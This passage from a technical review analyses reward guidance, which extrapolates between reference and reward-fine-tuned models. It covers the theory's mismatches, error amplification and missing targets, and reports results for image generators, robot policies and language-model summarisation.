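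At the first token, token-wise guidance uses only the two models' probabilities for that token. It raises the ratio 2.60/2.72 to the third power, which gives 0.87, so it picks B about 47 per cent of the time. This makes B rarer, whereas the exact target makes it much more common. After B, the next choice determines the reward, and there the token-wise rule is exact, picking the good continuation 99 per cent of the time. The error at the first token lowers the expected reward to 1.46, compared with 1.82 under the exact target. The fine-tuned model alone achieves 1.21.

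The exact rule multiplies a token's probability by the average of exp(wr/β) over its continuations. Token-wise guidance instead uses the average of exp(r/β), raised to the power w. When w > 1, the second factor is never larger than the first, and it falls furthest short for tokens whose continuations vary widely in reward. Token-wise guidance therefore undervalues these tokens relative to those with more predictable rewards, even when the sampler could reliably pick the good continuation afterwards.

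The diffusion error has the same source, because a noisy image also has many possible completions. But guidance overshot the target in the Gaussian example and fell short in reward in the token example. The same nominal weight can act like a larger or smaller one, depending on the task.

### When the fine-tuned model is not the optimum

Even a perfect sampler would extrapolate only the change that training made. If training stopped early, the result depends on which part of the intended change is missing.

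A uniform shortfall in the tilt is harmless because a larger guidance weight can correct it. If the fine-tuned model has 60 per cent of the full tilt, its probabilities contain the factor exp(0.6r/β), and a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, restores the intended optimum. Developers therefore have a reason to use a weight above one to make up for missing training, even if they chose β correctly.

But a model may learn some distinctions before others during training. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C (rewards 0, 1 and 2), suppose training has reduced A to its ideal probability of 0.28 but has not yet separated B from C. B and C then keep their original ratio of three to one, with probabilities of 0.54 and 0.18. At w = 4, guidance almost eliminates A but leaves B at 0.74 and C at 0.25, whereas ideal training followed by the same weight would give C 0.95. The ratio of B to C stays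 at three to one at any weight because it is the same in both models. The expected reward at w = 4 is 1.24, against 1.94 in the ideal case.

A training method can also have a different optimum from the one in the theory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Flow-GRPO* adapted to image models, scores each output by how far its reward lies above or below the average of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where this training settles in the language-model version, leaving aside a rule that limits the size of each update. For large groups, the result is

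$$\pi(x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{1-\dfrac{r(x)-\bar r}{\beta\sigma}}$$

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the trained model itself. The theory behind guidance has an exponential where GRPO has 1/(1 − z). For small z the two are nearly equal. At z = 0.5 they are 1.65 and 2, and at z = 0.9 they are 2.46 and 10.

The difference has two sources. GRPO's designers meant its penalty to estimate the usual KL divergence, but Vojnovic and Yun show that the penalty has the gradient of the reverse KL divergence. They say it is unclear whether this was intended. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which changes the penalty coefficient from β to βσ. As the model concentrates on a few outputs, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens.

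For a question with one better and one worse answer, where the reference model gives the better one with probability 0.1, Vojnovic and Yun's formula predicts that GRPO with β = 1 raises that probability to 0.59. Retraining with β = 0.5 would raise it to 0.84. Guidance at w = 2 is supposed to imitate that retraining, but it gives 0.95. With β = 0.04, which they cite as a software default, GRPO already gives the better answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time at w = 1, as long as the reference model ever produces it. The size of the reward difference does not affect these results.

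Correcting the penalty and dropping the division by σ would restore the standard optimum. The finding about the penalty may not apply to the text-rendering model, since *Flow-GRPO* computes its penalty directly from the distance between velocities. Still, the shortfall that Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured suggests that trained models often miss the assumed optimum.

### Errors that grow with the weight

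The networks only approximate the scores or log probabilities that the formula requires. If the fine-tuned network has an error e_ft at some point and the reference network has an error e_ref, the combined output has the error

$$w\,e_{\mathrm{ft}} + (1-w)\,e_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

If the two networks' errors are independent and equal in size, combining them multiplies the error variance by w² + (w − 1)². This factor is 5 at w = 2, 13 at w = 3 and 25 at w = 4, so a typical error is 2.2, 3.6 and 5 times as large as in one network. When w is between 0 and 1, the weights average the errors, and w = 0.5 halves the variance.

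Errors that both networks share cancel out of the difference, so the weight doesn't amplify them. If the errors have correlation ρ, the factor becomes 1 + 2w(w − 1)(1 − ρ). At w = 3, a correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 13 to 2.2. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the reference network, so the two probably share much of their error. They probably share the least where fine-tuning changed the network most, which is also where guidance moves the output furthest.

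Some score errors do no harm until guidance is applied. Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, split each score error into a part that changes the density of the samples and a part that only moves samples around within it, as rotating a round cloud of points about its centre leaves the cloud unchanged. Training can leave much of the second part in place because it has no immediate effect on the distribution the model produces without guidance. But guided samples follow a different distribution, which the same error can change, just as the same rotation would displace a cloud that lies off-centre. Luo and colleagues call this error activation. For a class of Gaussian mixtures sampled deterministically, they prove that activated errors eventually account for most of the KL divergence between sampling with learned scores and sampling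 with exact ones.

Chidambaram and colleagues show that, for any level of score error above zero, they can construct data and networks with no more than that error for which a large enough weight sends nearly all samples outside the range of the data. In their two-group setting, a guided sample first moves past the edge of its group, into a region where the noisy training data are very sparse, and then returns. A small score error in that region can keep the sample from returning.

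More accurate networks barely help in this construction. Apart from constants and minor factors, the guidance weight at which sampling breaks down grows like the square root of log log(1/ε), where ε is the squared error. Reducing ε from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹² raises that square root only from 1.4 to 1.8. The construction is a worst case designed to fail, so we can't infer from it how often real models behave this way.

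Although the extrapolation in guidance can amplify an error, it can also make the error matter less by moving samples to where the networks are accurate. Bradley and Nakkiran trained a small network on a distribution with one dominant cluster and eleven minor ones, and the network learned the scores well only near the dominant cluster. Without guidance, its samples were visibly less accurate than those from exact scores. At a weight of 3, both sets of samples gathered around the dominant cluster, so most of the gap between them disappeared, but so did the minor clusters.

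### Rare tokens

In language models, amplified errors are most harmful for tokens to which the reference model assigns near-zero probability. The formula at w = 2 divides by the reference probability, so a very small probability produces a very large weight.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.000001 under the reference model and 0.001 under the fine-tuned one. Its unnormalised weight at w = 2 is 0.001²/0.000001, or 1. A sensible token with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 gets 0.6²/0.5, or 0.72. If a third token holds all the remaining probability, the rare token's share is 49 per cent at w = 2 and 99.9 per cent at w = 3, although the fine-tuned model alone would choose it once in a thousand tries.

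This could be right if the rare token really does lead to much higher rewards. But the calculation depends on a probability of one in a million, which a network has few examples to learn accurately from. If the true reference probability were one in a hundred thousand, the rare token's weight at w = 2 would be 0.1 and its share would be 9 per cent. A tenfold error in the reference probability causes a tenfold error in the weight at w = 2 and a hundredfold error at w = 3.

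When the reward has known limits, the theory rules out some of these jumps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.2, ideal fine-tuning cannot change the odds between two tokens by a factor of more than e⁵, or about 148. In the example, the odds changed by a factor of 833, so at least part of that change would have to come from error or from training that did not follow the assumed objective.

A single bad token also affects everything after it, because both models then continue from text that neither would normally produce. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a chat model sampled at a weight of 10 still refused to help make a fake credit card, but its sentences began to lose coherence. Giving rare tokens too much probability would produce this kind of breakdown, though one example is not enough to establish the cause. Most practical fixes keep such tokens out of the calculation.

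### Targets that do not exist

If a reward has a maximum, the tilted probabilities can always be normalized to add up to one. But the difference between two learned networks may be unbounded, and a large guidance weight can then leave no valid distribution for guidance to sample from.

Suppose again that the reference model is N(0, 1), and that the fine-tuned model has variance v. At weight w, the reciprocal of the target's variance is 1 − w + w/v. For w = 2 this is 2/v − 1, which reaches zero at v = 2. The formula then assigns the same density to every real number, which no probability distribution can do. For larger v, the density would rise without limit away from zero.

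A fine-tuned model that is only slightly wider than its reference has the same problem at a higher weight. The target exists only for weights below v/(v − 1), where v is the ratio of the fine-tuned model's variance to the reference's. This limit is 3 for v = 1.5 and 11 for v = 1.1. Reward fine-tuning usually narrows a distribution, but an image has many dimensions, and the target doesn't exist if the fine-tuned model is too wide in even one direction.

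With v = 2 and w = 2, the predicted distribution does not exist, but the deterministic sampler still finishes normally and without a warning. The combined score points toward zero at every positive noise level and vanishes only as the noise does. The resulting samples look ordinary and have variance v^w, or 4. Token-by-token sampling avoids this particular problem because the vocabulary is finite, so next-token probabilities can always be rescaled to sum to one.

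### Near one and far above it

The mismatches and the amplification of errors are zero at w = 1 and still small at w = 1.1. At that weight, the deterministic sampler's variance in the Gaussian example is 2 per cent too low, token-wise guidance produces B 48.7 per cent of the time instead of 50.0, and independent network errors have 22 per cent more variance than those of one network. Any difference between the fine-tuned model and the assumed optimum is already fully present at w = 1, so near that weight it matters more than the other effects. If the model is simply undertrained, a slightly larger weight reduces the difference.

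By w = 4, the deterministic sampler's variance is less than a third of the target, and token-wise guidance picks B 45 per cent of the time instead of the exact 93 per cent. The rare token that tied with ordinary ones at w = 2 now outweighs them by about a million to one. Both mismatches would occur even with perfect networks, and alone they mostly make outputs too uniform, too extreme or too cautious. Broken outputs are more likely to come from network errors, which can move samples into regions where neither model has learned anything useful.

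Jin and colleagues' text-rendering result at w = 2.2 falls between these extremes. At that weight, the variance in the Gaussian example is off by about 30 per cent. Guidance could also multiply the variance of the network error by anywhere from just over one to more than six, depending on how much of the error the two networks share. Developers would have to measure this shared error for each pair of models.

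## Results in image generators and robot policies

Jin and colleagues tried RLG on nine combinations of image model and task. A weight above one improved the main score in all nine, and the extra gain ranged from barely measurable to half the gain from training. In four, the score had started to fall by the highest weight they tested. Robot policies show a similar pattern in simulation, but there is much less evidence from physical robots.

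### How RLG draws an image

RLG needs a reference model and a fine-tuned version of it. Jin and colleagues used fine-tuned versions that other groups had already released. The sampler starts from random noise. At each step, it applies the guidance formula to the two models' velocities and passes the result to an ordinary differential equation solver, which updates the image.

All their experiments used 20 steps and 512 × 512 pixel images. The prompt weight stayed at the generally recommended value for each model: 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, 5.0 for Stable Diffusion XL and 4.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Only the reward guidance weight changed between runs.

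The models were fine-tuned with quite different methods. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was tuned with DPO, and Stable Diffusion XL with step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), which compares images during denoising as well as at the end. Three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium were tuned with GRPO, each for a different reward. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 were tuned with DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method for diffusion models.

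### Gains over the fine-tuned model

Each task has its own automatic score. GenEval consists of 553 short prompts that specify objects, numbers, colours and positions, and an object detector checks whether the image matches. PickScore is a model trained to predict which of two images people would choose for a prompt. For inpainting, where the model fills in a masked part of a photograph, the score comes from a reward model trained on nearly 51,000 human judgements. In personalised generation, the model makes new pictures of a particular subject, such as someone's dog, and DINO similarity measures how closely they resemble the reference photographs. The file-size tasks compare the sizes of JPEG files from the tuned and original models across 180 pictures of animals.

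| Task and model | Score | w = 0 | w = 1 | Best above 1 | Extra gain, relative to training's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, SD 3.5 Medium (GRPO) | OCR accuracy | 0.543 | 0.886 | 0.930 (w = 2.8) | 13% |
| Composition, SD 3.5 Medium (GRPO) | GenEval | 64.44 | 93.20 | 94.35 (w = 1.4) | 4% |
| Preference, SD 3.5 Medium (GRPO) | PickScore | 21.75 | 23.29 | 23.59 (w = 2.6) | 19% |
| Preference, SD XL (SPO) | PickScore | 21.66 | 22.69 | 22.71 (w = 1.2) | 2% |
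| Preference, SD 1.5 (DPO) | PickScore | 20.03 | 20.39 | 20.56 (w = 2.4) | 47% |
| Inpainting, SD inpainting (PrefPaint) | Preference reward | 0.080 | 0.358 | 0.368 (w = 1.4) | 4% |
| Personalised images, IP-Adapter-Plus (PatchDPO) | DINO similarity | 0.692 | 0.724 | 0.730 (w = 1.2) | 19% |
| Larger files, SD 1.4 (DDPO) | Size relative to original | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.43 (w = 1.6) | 23% |
| Smaller files, SD 1.4 (DDPO) | Size relative to original | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.17 (w = 2.2) | 51% |

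Most of the improvement comes from training. For text, training adds 0.343, and guidance adds another 0.044, removing about two fifths of the errors left at w = 1.

The three preference models are easiest to compare at w = 1.4, the highest weight that Jin and colleagues tried on Stable Diffusion XL. If PickScore rose in proportion to w, this weight would add 40 per cent to the gain from training. It added 19 per cent for the DPO model, 12 per cent for the GRPO model and 2 per cent for the SPO model. The DPO model had gained the least from training, so its larger relative gain from guidance fits the idea that guidance can compensate for training that ended too early. But the SPO model gained less from training than the GRPO model and also had a smaller relative gain from guidance. The three models differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison is inconclusive.

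The GenEval gain is small enough that chance could account for part of it. The counting score rose from 92.81 to 94.69 per cent between w = 1 and w = 1.4. All the counting scores are multiples of 1/320, which suggests that each weight was tested on 320 images. If so, the improvement is six images. The score for giving each of two objects its correct colour rose from 84.0 to 86.5 per cent. Prompts for a single object were already at 100 per cent.

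### Where the gains stop

The overall GenEval score falls from 94.35 at w = 1.4 to 94.25 at w = 1.6, a difference too small to interpret. Inpainting scores also peak at 1.4, with 0.367, 0.368 and 0.366 at weights of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6.

File size has a clearer turning point. The model tuned for large files produces files 1.43 times the original size at w = 1.6, but only 1.37 times at w = 3. In theory, raising the weight cannot lower the average of the reward for which the fine-tuned model is optimal. Either that implicit reward differs from file size, or the sampler at w = 3 no longer follows the tilted distribution. The model tuned for small files produces files 0.18 times the original size at w = 1.6 and 0.17 times at w = 2.2. JPEG files have a minimum size, which limits how far this score can fall.

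The most detailed results are for the PickScore-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Jin and colleagues scored its images with three models, only one of which was used as the reward in training. They also report win rates, the percentage of comparisons in which the guided image scored higher than an image from another model.

| w | PickScore (training reward) | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | PickScore win rate over fine-tuned model | ImageReward win rate over reference |
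|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23.29 | 1.40 | 6.45 | – | 82.7% |
| 1.4 | 23.48 | 1.40 | 6.54 | 75.0% | 82.7% |
| 1.8 | 23.56 | 1.41 | 6.60 | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| 2.2 | 23.58 | 1.39 | 6.64 | 73.7% | 78.9% |
| 2.4 | 23.58 | 1.39 | 6.66 | 72.8% | 77.5% |
| 2.8 | 23.56 | 1.36 | 6.68 | – | – |

Average PickScore rises slowly until w = 2.6, but the win rate over the fine-tuned model is highest at w = 1.8. Above 1.8, guidance makes more of the images worse than those from the fine-tuned model, while larger gains on other images keep the average high.

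ImageReward shows this more strongly. The average score barely changes between w = 1 and w = 2.4, but the tuned model's win rate over the reference model drops by five points. If ties are rare, the reference model won 17 per cent of comparisons at w = 1 and 22 per cent at w = 2.4. The win rates are all multiples of 1/2048, so they probably come from 2,048 pairs of images. With that many pairs, each rate has a sampling error of about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain a five-point drop.

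The aesthetic score rises throughout. Since ImageReward also measures how well a picture matches its prompt, one explanation is that the pictures become more attractive but follow their prompts less closely. We can't confirm this from the averages alone.

### Did image quality suffer?

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the average aesthetic score falls from 5.20 at w = 1 to 5.00 at w = 2.8. They describe the gain in text accuracy as coming "without much impact on the aesthetic score". In a figure caption, they make the stronger claim that guidance corrects the lettering without any loss in image quality. That may be true of the few selected signs the caption refers to, but it isn't true of the average score.

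Guidance lowered the aesthetic score by 0.20 points, the same amount as training, which had lowered it from 5.40 to 5.20. Training raised text accuracy by 0.343, but guidance raised it by only 0.044, about an eighth as much. The accuracy gain also shrinks at higher weights. Raising w from 1 to 1.6 adds 0.024 to accuracy and lowers the aesthetic score by 0.07, while raising it from 2.2 to 2.8 adds only 0.009 with the same drop in score.

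Someone who needs a legible sign may gladly accept this. The score is also only a model's estimate of visual appeal, and it moves in the opposite direction for the PickScore-tuned model. Still, the numbers are inconsistent with a general claim that quality is unaffected.

Several tasks have no quality measure besides the task's own score. Neither the GenEval results nor the file-size results include an aesthetic score. One would be especially interesting for file size, because an image that compresses to a sixth of its original size has probably lost most of its detail.

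Software produced all of these scores. Jin and colleagues report no human ratings, diversity measures or FID. The abstract of the version they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covers the same range of tasks and doesn't mention these measures either.

The most serious gap is the lack of a diversity measure, because theory predicts that a larger weight concentrates the output on fewer images. PickScore, ImageReward and OCR accuracy each score one image at a time, so a model that produced nearly the same image for every random seed could do as well as one that produced varied images. Ho and Salimans saw variety shrink under prompt guidance, and the same could happen under reward guidance without showing in these tables.

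A comparison at equal computation is also missing. RLG runs two networks at every step, so 20 steps take about as much computation as 40 steps of the fine-tuned model alone. In *Flow-GRPO*, where 40 steps were the default, the text model came close to RLG's best accuracy without reward guidance. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but taking more steps might provide some of the same benefit.

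### Comparison with retrained models

Higher scores show that guidance moves images in the rewarded direction, but not that a weight of w has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty by w. Cheng and colleagues tested this equivalence more directly with DB-KLA, one of their Diffusion Blend algorithms, which uses the same formula as RLG. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward ImageReward with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and sampled at weights from 0 to 2. For comparison, they trained separate models with the corresponding penalties, such as a coefficient of 0.05 for w = 2.

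The average reward under guidance closely followed that of the retrained models, and the images looked similar. On some prompts, the retrained model still gave an object the wrong colour, while guidance with a weight above one produced the correct colour. Cheng and colleagues suggest using such differences to diagnose under- or over-optimised training.

They designed the test to be favourable to the theory. Training used only 25 prompts, all combinations of colours and objects, because reinforcement learning converges reliably at that scale and the derivation assumes convergence. The 1,000 test prompts were of the same kind. Two distributions can also have the same average reward but differ in other ways, such as how varied the images are.

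We also shouldn't expect the match to continue at much higher weights. Cheng and colleagues derived a bound on the error of the approximation that DB-KLA relies on. One term of the bound is the standard deviation of exp(r/β) divided by its mean, both taken over all the images that a noisy image could become. This ratio measures how uncertain the final reward still is.

Suppose a noisy image has a one in ten chance of becoming an image with a reward of 1, and otherwise gets a reward of 0. The standard deviation of exp(reward/β), divided by its mean, is then 0.44 at β = 1, 1.17 at β = 0.5 and 2.5 at β = 0.25. The method's error can therefore grow quickly as the effective penalty β shrinks, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their method might fail if β shrinks dramatically. The bound on the error is tighter near the end of denoising, when the noisy image largely determines the final reward.

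### Mixing models tuned for different rewards

Diffusion Blend is mainly a method for combining several rewards. Its DB-MPA algorithm fine-tunes a separate model for each reward and, at each sampling step, averages the models' outputs using positive weights that add up to one. DB-MPA therefore interpolates between tuned models, whereas guidance with a weight above one extrapolates away from the reference.

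Cheng and colleagues tested it with ImageReward and VILA, a model that scores visual appeal. Here are the results when both rewards count equally.

| Method | ImageReward | VILA | Average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.18 | 5.5 |
| Model retrained on the combined reward | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 5.5 |
| DB-MPA (mixed outputs) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 11.1 |
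| Averaged parameters | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 | 5.5 |

Mixing the outputs of two tuned models with DB-MPA matched retraining on the combined reward. Averaging the parameters of the same two models achieved less than a quarter of the improvement. At other weightings, DB-MPA scored slightly below retraining, by about 0.04 when one reward counted four times as much as the other. Its advantage over parameter averaging grew with more rewards. With four tuned models, DB-MPA improved the scores by an average of 0.41, compared with 0.05 for parameter averaging.

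They also tried two rewards that conflict. A model tuned for small JPEG files scored 1.52 on compressibility but −0.40 on VILA. Their text gives the original model's VILA score as 0.48, but their main results give −0.14, so the size of the drop is unclear. An equal mix of the JPEG-tuned and VILA-tuned models scored 1.00 on compressibility and 0.18 on VILA. No score in RLG's file-size experiment would detect a side effect like this loss of visual appeal.

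Users who dislike the lower aesthetic score in text rendering can mix in a second model tuned for appearance, though they must have that model, while RLG needs only one fine-tuned model. Cheng and colleagues kept the KL coefficient at 0.1 in their mixing experiments, so these results do not cover mixtures pushed beyond the original strength of training.

Mixing models takes no more compute than running one if the sampler picks one model at random at each denoising step, with probabilities equal to the weights, and uses only that model's output. This took 5.6 seconds per image instead of 11.1 and gave an average reward of 0.23 instead of 0.24. It does not work for guidance weights above one, because the reference model's weight, 1 − w, is then negative and can't be a probability.

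### Guidance for robot policies

Many robot policies also use diffusion or flow matching. They turn random noise into an action, such as a set of joint movements, based on the robot's current state. A policy that learns by copying recorded behaviour also copies the mistakes in the recordings.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, proposed CFGRL, which applies classifier-free guidance to actions to outperform the recorded behaviour. A label marks whether each recorded action was good, and training hides the label on 10 per cent of examples. The unlabelled policy, which imitates the recorded behaviour, is the reference, and the policy conditioned on good actions takes the place of the fine-tuned model. CFGRL does not train the policy with reinforcement learning.

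Frans and colleagues justify this with what they call product policies. The advantage of an action, A(s, a), is how much more future reward it brings than the reference policy would collect on average from state s. A product policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by a function of its advantage:

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) = \frac{f(A(s,a))^{w}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}{Z_w(s)}$$

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z_w(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. The function f is bounded and never negative, and it never decreases as the advantage rises. If f is an exponential function, this is the tilted distribution from KL-penalised training.

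Such a policy is at least as good as the reference. Actions with higher expected reward get at least as much weight from f, so reweighting cannot lower the average expected reward in any state. This is because when two quantities rise together, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages (Chebyshev's sum inequality). The policy improvement theorem extends the result to whole sequences of actions, so a policy whose choices are at least as good in every state also earns at least as much reward overall.

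Suppose a robot can pick up a cup in three ways, which succeed 10, 70 and 90 per cent of the time, and the recorded behaviour uses them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Copying this behaviour succeeds 44 per cent of the time. If f equals the chance of success, guidance raises the success rate to 71 per cent at w = 1 and 82 per cent at w = 3.

The guarantee compares the product policy only with the reference, so it doesn't imply that w = 3 is better than w = 1 when a task takes many actions. The advantage of an action is defined as if the reference policy chose all later actions, but the guided policy chooses those too. An action that is good when the reference policy follows it may be a poor choice when the guided policy does.

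### Reaching a goal

The cup example resembles goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions that preceded a given outcome in the recordings. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given a goal is proportional to its ordinary probability times its chance of leading to that goal. Conditioning on the goal therefore gives a product policy with w = 1. Guidance can raise w above 1 without estimating how valuable each action is.

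Frans and colleagues tried this with a weight of 3 on 24 simulated tasks, including mazes, a humanoid body, object manipulation and puzzles. Compared with the goal-conditioned policy at w = 1, the success rate rose on 17 tasks, stayed the same on four and fell on three. The average success rate rose from 19 to 24 per cent across the 17 tasks where the policy received exact positions, and from 10 to 17 per cent across the seven where it received camera images.

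The gains varied by task. Success rose from 4 to 30 per cent in the largest maze for a simple point-shaped robot, and from 13 to 37 per cent in picking and placing a single cube from camera images. But on the hardest puzzles, neither policy succeeded more than a few per cent of the time. Guidance can only shift probability toward useful actions that the recorded behaviour already contains.

Guidance helped more in a two-level version, where one policy chose intermediate goals and another chose the movements to reach them. With a weight of 3 at both levels, average success on the 17 position-based tasks rose from 28 to 41 per cent. For a humanoid in a medium-sized maze, success rose from 23 to 64 per cent.

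### Learning from recordings with rewards

A second set of experiments used recordings with rewards. Frans and colleagues trained a value function to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, then labeled the action positive if its advantage was zero or higher and negative otherwise. They compared CFGRL with several established ways of turning the same value function into a policy.

CFGRL had or tied for the highest average success rate on 13 of 17 simulated tasks. When placing a square nut over a peg, using recordings from skilled operators, it succeeded 50 per cent of the time, while the best alternative succeeded 16 per cent of the time. But in one point-robot maze it reached 75 per cent, while two of the alternatives reached 98 per cent, and in a maze with teleporters for a four-legged robot it reached 19 per cent, while an alternative reached 38 per cent.

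These figures are hard to attribute to weights above one. For each task, Frans and colleagues chose the best of five weights from 1 to 3, and the results table does not show how much the higher ones contributed. Each task also had only four training runs, and the scores varied a lot. The 75 per cent score in the point-robot maze has a standard deviation of 43 points.

The practical benefit of CFGRL is clearer, because one training run is enough for any number of guidance weights. The competing methods set the balance between reward and faithfulness to the recordings during training, so trying four values takes four training runs. Someone still has to test each CFGRL weight in the simulator or on the robot to find which works best.

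### The yes/no label puzzle

Frans and colleagues report that varying the weight improved performance, although they point out that, in theory, those five weights should all have given the same result. A yes/no label corresponds to a function f that is 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones. Raising 1 or 0 to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so the product policy is the same at every weight above zero.

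In the cup example, the recorded behaviour succeeds 44 per cent of the time, so the second and third grips have positive advantages and the first has a negative one. The conditioned policy never uses the first grip and chooses the other two with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same ratio as in the recordings. It succeeds 78 per cent of the time. At w = 3, the formula cubes these probabilities and divides by the squares of the reference probabilities, which gives 0.6 and 0.4 again. The label does not record that the third grip is better than the second, so no weight can shift probability from the second to the third.

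Frans and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but imperfect learning could account for it. Recordings rarely contain exactly the same state and action twice, so the network generalises from similar examples, some of which have the opposite label. It may learn to treat the three grips as good 10, 80 and 95 per cent of the time. The function f then has three values instead of two, so the weight matters again. Raising w from 1 to 3 increases the third grip's probability from 0.40 to 0.53. The error is useful here because actions just above the threshold are more likely to have mixed labels than actions far above it.

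Another possible explanation is the sampler, and it would apply even to a perfect network. CFGRL uses a deterministic sampler, and such samplers drift toward the passing outputs that lie farthest from the failing ones. Chidambaram and colleagues proved this for data with two separate groups. The drift improves the policy if the best actions also lie far from the bad ones, but makes it worse if they lie close to the boundary. For example, a tight turn around an obstacle might be both the fastest route and the one nearest to a collision.

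The simplest remedy is to replace the yes/no label with a graded function, which Frans and colleagues note would make the product policy depend on w as intended. The goal-conditioned experiments already use a graded function, since an action's chance of reaching the goal can take any value between 0 and 1. The gains at w = 3 in those experiments are therefore better evidence for the theory than the gains with yes/no labels.

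### When policies diverge from the data

Success usually rose with the guidance weight, but on some tasks it fell once the weight passed a certain point, which differed between tasks. Frans and colleagues attribute the drop to policies moving too far from the recorded data.

The clearest decline in their results at w = 3 was in the two-level version of a large maze for the point robot, where success fell from 75 to 57 per cent. The other declines were five points or less, about as large as the variation between training runs. The 57 per cent is still far better than plain copying, which never solved that maze, so the decline does not contradict the guarantee.

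Overshooting can do more harm in a robot policy than in an image generator, which starts each picture afresh. An unusual action takes the robot to a state that the recordings rarely cover. The network's next action is less reliable there, and the errors can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

Frans and colleagues compared two ways to represent the two policies: a single network that receives the label as an input, and two separate networks. The single network generally performed better and tolerated higher weights, which they attribute to shared representations. This also fits the way guidance amplifies errors, since errors that both policies share cancel out of the difference between them.

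### Physical robots

Frans and colleagues tested CFGRL only in simulation. The robotics company Physical Intelligence considered the same approach for a system that controls real robots and raised two objections to high weights. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Like a CFGRL policy, the model receives a yes/no label for whether an action's advantage is high enough.

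A footnote mentions earlier work that set the threshold for this label at zero and tuned the guidance weight at run time. According to the footnote, a drawback of this approach is that high weights can push actions to the corners of the range the policy has learned and make the robot behave aggressively. An action consists of several numbers, such as the speed of each joint, and at a corner several of them are at their extremes at once. Drift toward the edge would look like this on a robot, although the footnote gives no measurements.

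The other objection is that combining velocities changes only the part of the model that uses flow matching. Another part is autoregressive, meaning that it produces tokens one at a time like a language model. Guiding both parts would require a second rule for the tokens, such as the combination of logits in DeRa.

Raising the threshold is an alternative to raising the weight. In the cup example, the three grips have advantages of −0.34, 0.26 and 0.46. With a threshold of 0.3 instead of zero, only the third grip counts as good, and the conditioned policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time at w = 1. This avoids extrapolation, but the threshold is fixed during training, and raising it leaves fewer positive examples to learn from. In this example, the share of recorded actions labelled positive drops from 50 to 20 per cent.

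Despite these objections, weights above one remain in use for robot policies. *DistAL* (2026) fine-tunes a VLA model on recordings of its own deployment, again with a yes/no label that is sometimes hidden during training. The label is positive when the reward collected over the episode exceeds a value function's prediction by more than a set threshold. At run time, the method uses a guidance weight above one to steer the velocity toward actions with a positive label. The label and the weight both affect how strongly the robot favours good actions, so isolating the effect of the extra weight would require a comparison with w = 1 on the same robot and with the same label.

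## Results in language models

In language models, weights moderately above one usually produce answers that score higher with automated judges. Skills the reward did not cover, such as arithmetic or keeping track of a conversation, often get worse at the same weights. The best weight has ranged from below 1 to 26, largely because some fine-tuned models had received far more training than others. Most tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

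### Two summarisation tests

DeRa combines the two models' logits, draws one token, appends it to the response and repeats until the response ends. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested whether this loop could stand in for retraining with a penalty of β/w. They first used a reward that a program could compute exactly. They trained T5-small, a small language model, to summarise news articles, then used PPO with β = 0.1 to control the length of its summaries. Summaries of 40 to 50 tokens earned a reward of 0, and all others earned −1.

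As the weight rose, more summaries were within the rewarded range. Models retrained with the matching penalties earned similar rewards and produced a similar spread of lengths. But for both guided and retrained models, quality fell as the reward rose, as judged by PaLM 2, a much larger Google model that compared their summaries with the reference model's. Guidance closely matched retraining, including its over-optimisation of a reward that a model can earn in full by copying the article and stopping after 45 tokens.

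Liu and colleagues next tested summarisation of Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. They aligned the larger T5-Large model with β = 0.1 and sampled at weights from 0.5 to 10, which correspond to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. For each of 1,000 posts, PaLM 2 chose the better of two summaries, shown in random order. Summaries sampled at weights above one beat the aligned model's, as did those from models retrained with the matching smaller penalties, so the original penalty had been too strong.

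When Liu and colleagues used DPO to align a model for the same task, again with β = 0.1, weights below one did better instead. The same nominal penalty was therefore too weak for this model, although it had been too strong for the previous one.

The win rates of guided and retrained models stayed close at weights above one, but the gap between them in pairwise accuracy, a stricter measure, widened as the weight rose. Pairwise accuracy is how often a model assigns the higher average log probability per token to whichever of two existing summaries people preferred. Liu and colleagues concluded that guidance approximates the retrained distribution poorly at these weights. The two findings are compatible because a judge determines win rates from finished summaries alone, and two models can write equally good summaries while assigning quite different probabilities to the same text.

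### Copying and broken text

Liu and colleagues also aligned a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments for and against a proposal as prose without adding anything. They had only 91 examples, 11 of which they reserved for evaluation, and they report sample outputs instead of scores.

In one example about student debt, the response at w = 0.011, which is nearly the reference model, included invented points, such as a claim that the debt falls hardest on low-income borrowers. At w = 2, the response stated both arguments correctly in connected prose. At w = 5, it copied the arguments word for word, with stray digits and text fragments between them.

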